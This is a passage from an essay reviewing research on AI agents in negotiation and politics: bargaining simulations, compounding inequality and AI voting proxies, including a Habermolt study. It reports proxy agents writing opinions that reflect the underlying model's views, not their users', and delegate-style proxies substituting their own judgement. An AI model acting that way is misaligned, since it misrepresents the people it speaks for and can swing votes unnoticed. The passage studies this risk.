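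The rules can matter as well as the agents' skill. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes simulations in which four agents shared a common resource. When the agents had equal powers, they got nearly equal payoffs. Giving one agent a dominant role reduced a measure of equality by an average of 4%, 10% or 20%, depending on the version of the game. In the most unequal version, the dominant agent took 95.5% of the remaining resource when it ran on GPT-4o-mini and 20.5% when it ran on o3. This supports Kulveit's case for institutions, because without them people would depend on the restraint of an agent that somebody else controls.

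### From small markets to whole societies

Taken at face value, these experiments suggest that people with weaker agents would usually lose something, but not everything. Paying 2% more is like a small sales tax and wouldn't disempower anyone. But losses in an economy can compound, which an experiment that ends when the deal is done doesn't capture. Suppose ordinary people own half of a country's wealth, and their half grows by 4% a year while the other half grows by 6%. After 30 years they would own about 36% of the total.

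The experiments also fixed the rules in advance. In practice, a company that wins a negotiation can spend the proceeds on lobbying for rules that favour it in the next one. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) adds that people and companies may differ in how many agents they have as well as how good those agents are. A company could run thousands of agents to look for weaknesses in a regulation, and a test of one buyer against one seller can't measure the effect of that.

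But real markets have protections that the experiments left out. A buyer who gets a bad offer can often go to another seller, and courts can refuse to enforce some unfair contracts. Kapoor and colleagues suggest letting users instruct their agents to deal only with agents of equal capability. This could work in a market for second-hand bicycles, but it wouldn't help someone negotiating with the only hospital in town. Liang and Xu's results suggest that two equally capable agents may still split the gains very unequally.

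The bargaining studies are least informative about Kulveit's coordination objection, because each agent in them bargained for itself. A better test would set one company against several hundred people with equally capable agents and measure how often those agents managed to act together. Even that test would leave out elections, police and armies, which determine whether people can keep what their agents win.

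### AI as a political proxy

Some writers want AI to represent people in politics directly. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders' book *Rewiring Democracy*, starts with an assistant that learns a person's political views and advises them on candidates and ballot measures. With its help, people could vote on hundreds of measures instead of a few, and choose among several versions of a policy instead of voting yes or no. More speculatively, the assistant could vote on people's behalf, or debate and vote in a giant legislature with one AI proxy for each citizen. It would ask for instructions when it was unsure of someone's view or when an issue was among those they cared about most.

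The proposal could give more influence to people who lack the time to take part in politics. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, gives the example of local government proceedings, which affect many residents but are hard for most to attend regularly. An AI that knew a resident's preferences could take part for them, and the same approach might later extend to state and federal lawmaking. Caputo expects substantial benefits even from a partial version in which the AI only notifies people when lawmakers take up something that matters to them.

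These writers disagree about what a proxy should be. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes personal "digital twins" that represent a citizen's political preferences. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) compares the AI to a hired delegate, such as a lawyer, who works for the client's interests and adds expertise. A twin should vote as the citizen would have, mistakes included, while a delegate might vote for a different policy because it would serve the citizen's aims better. The delegate therefore has much more room to substitute its own judgement.

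### Whether a predicted vote is one's own

If an AI votes against every measure that raises property tax because a voter told it to, the votes are plausibly the voter's own. Britain already lets people appoint someone to vote for them on similar terms. Predicting the voter's view on a question they have never considered is different, because they may not have one. Schneier and Sanders argue that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate. If AI proxies debate for them, people may lose the habit of forming views, or come to accept the AI's account of what they think.

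Some early evidence on how well AI represents people comes from Habermolt, a public website where an AI agent interviews each user, keeps a written profile and joins online deliberations while the user is away. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compares 766 opinions that agents wrote from these profiles alone with 33 that followed an interview on the topic. Opinions in the same deliberation were more alike when written from profiles alone, with an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 after an interview, on a scale where 1 means identical. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from profiles alone began with the same phrase. Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive, so the agents may have been expressing the underlying model's usual views instead of their users'.

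The interview sample was small, and people who sit through an interview may differ from those who don't. But even a modest bias towards the model's own views could change the result of a vote. Suppose 48% of voters support a measure and 52% oppose it. If proxies record the wrong vote for one voter in ten on each side, they record 48.4% support, and the measure still fails. If they record every supporter correctly but record one opponent in ten as a supporter, they record 53.2% support, and the measure wrongly passes, even though these proxies record about 95% of votes correctly and the first set only 90%.

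Voters could correct such errors if they checked their proxies' work, but on Habermolt only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. Users could do so at any time and got a weekly email about something their agent had done. Some of those who revised nothing may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, and some may never have read it. If an election counted every uncorrected prediction as a vote, no one could tell which voters were satisfied and which had never looked.

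A proxy could instead prepare a ballot and submit nothing until the voter has approved each choice. This would leave the decision with the voter, but people too busy to check the ballot would again go unrepresented, and others might approve a long ballot without reading it. Caputo's partial version avoids the second problem because it has no ballot to approve. It notifies a resident that the council will vote on Tuesday about her street, and she has to decide what she thinks.
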